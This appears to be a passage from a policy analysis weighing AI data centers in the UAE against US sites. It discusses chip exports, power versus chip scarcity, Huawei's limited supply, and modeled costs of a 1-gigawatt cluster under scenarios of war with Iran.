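The concern that early concessions are hard to reverse is partly right. Washington can stop future shipments but can't take back chips that have arrived. The UAE's new export status is harder to undo because moving the country back to its old category would publicly demote an ally, whereas leaving it there would have done Washington little harm.

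### Whether chips or power are scarcer

Supporters of Gulf sites say the United States is short of electricity for data centers, while some critics say chips are in short supply. If American sites have no power for more chips, sending some to Abu Dhabi puts them to use sooner. If chips are the limit, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to a data center elsewhere.

Power does limit data center construction in the United States. In an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was power, "not a compute glut." If chipmakers sell about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 72 percent go to the United States, the American share will need roughly 14 gigawatts at the GB300's efficiency. By comparison, one estimate in the Carnegie paper is that the whole country added only 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock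 capacity between 2000 and 2023, though growth has sped up since.

Chip production still limits the world's total AI computing capacity. Developers usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction, so a delayed site seldom leaves a full set idle, and the supplier can sell them to someone whose building is ready. In May 2026 the lowest on-demand price for a GB200, which pairs two Blackwell chips with a processor, was $10.50 an hour, a sign that buyers want more running chips than they can get. That price could reflect a shortage of either power or chips.

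For now, a Gulf site mostly changes where chips run, with a modest gain when they start sooner than they would elsewhere. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would take only about 1.4 percent of the chips that American sites have to power in 2026. Larger Gulf orders could persuade manufacturers to expand, but new chip factories take years to build.

Not all of the Gulf's new power capacity adds to the world's total, because the UAE's new gas plants need turbines from the same backlogged manufacturers that supply Texas. Solar panels and batteries add more because they don't need turbines.

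Who uses the chips matters as much as where they are. If OpenAI rents all of Stargate UAE, American companies have as much computing as they would if the chips were elsewhere, but some of it is within range of Iranian drones. If G42 uses the chips for its own models, American companies have less computing.

### What Huawei could supply

Huawei is the obvious Chinese competitor, but it has few chips to export. In August 2026 it offered the Egyptian government 2,008 of its Ascend chips (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Together they would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, less than 1 percent of the roughly 64,000 that the first Abu Dhabi buildings can hold. Huawei had spent more than a year seeking foreign buyers without completing a sale. It had offered Gulf and Southeast Asian customers a couple of thousand of its second-best chips because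 it couldn't make enough of the best.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing as the United States in 2026. If US output is 25 million H100-equivalents, China's would be 250,000 to 500,000, enough to fill the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi once or twice. Chinese companies want those chips themselves, so if Washington refused to allow chip exports, a gigawatt campus would be mostly empty for several years.

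The warning about Huawei is more convincing for smaller projects. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million government AI project despite an American warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). A ministry that wants a few thousand chips could be a realistic customer, and the State Department took the Egyptian offer seriously enough to seek a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

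China also has a strong position in the Gulf that doesn't depend on AI chips. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Chinese data centers and telecom networks already operating there, along with cheap open models that governments can run themselves. Selling Nvidia chips does little to displace these, and a Gulf company can run a Chinese model on American hardware.

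### A 1-gigawatt training cluster

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find similar results at 1 gigawatt, because most costs grow in proportion to capacity. Multiplying their figures by ten gives an American site a lifetime value of about $100 billion. The table shows how the UAE compares under different assumptions.

| Assumption | UAE site compared with a US site |
|---|---|
| No war | $3.5 billion better |
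| Short war: 6-month delay, insurance at 0.5% of the site's cost a year | $1.7 billion worse |
| Long war: 1-year delay, insurance at 1% | $7.8 billion worse |
| Short war, and the US site waits an extra year for power | $3.7 billion better |
| Long war, and the US site waits an extra year for power | $2.4 billion worse |

Most of these results depend on delay. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would overtake the UAE even without a war. Electricity prices matter much less. In the model, doubling the American price from about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $4.4 billion in costs at this scale, so a 1-cent discount in Abu Dhabi would save about $0.6 billion.

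Insurance could matter more than the table implies. The Carnegie paper cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million per $100 million insured after the fighting began. At that rate, covering a $38 billion site would cost $1.9 billion a year, ten times the short-war assumption. Five years of such premiums would exceed any difference in the table, though rates may have fallen since.

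OpenAI's calculation may be quite different from the model's. G42 probably owns the chips, so it would bear the war risk unless it passed the cost on through the rent. If Emirati funds accept a low return, a site that compares poorly in the model can still be cheap for its tenant. OpenAI would still lose time if the site opened late or Iran hit it.

### The same cluster for regional inference

If the cluster is used to answer users' questions instead, revenue matters most. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, or $8.5 billion for a gigawatt. That is more than twice the UAE's prewar advantage. The model assumes that chips are busy 70 percent of the time and earn the same revenue in every country. If a Gulf site were busy only 63 percent of the time, its revenue would fall by a tenth and its value by about $17 billion. A site would gain about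 as much if its customers paid a tenth more for computing under their own country's law.

People in the Gulf are unlikely to use all the capacity of a one-gigawatt site by themselves. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the site would hold about 435,000 chips in 6,000 racks. If each rack produced 100,000 tokens a second, the total would be about 52 trillion tokens a day, or about 870,000 for each of the roughly 60 million people in the Gulf states. AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots, but the operator would still need many customers in South Asia, Africa and Europe.

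Sites in those regions would compete for the same customers. India ranks fifth in the Carnegie model and would rise to second if its projects opened a year sooner. Unlike a site in Abu Dhabi, an Indian site could also serve customers whose data has to stay in India.

An inference operator can also start smaller, perhaps opening 100 or 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi and adding buildings as customers sign up. A developer planning a frontier training run has to commit to the whole site before knowing how the war will go.
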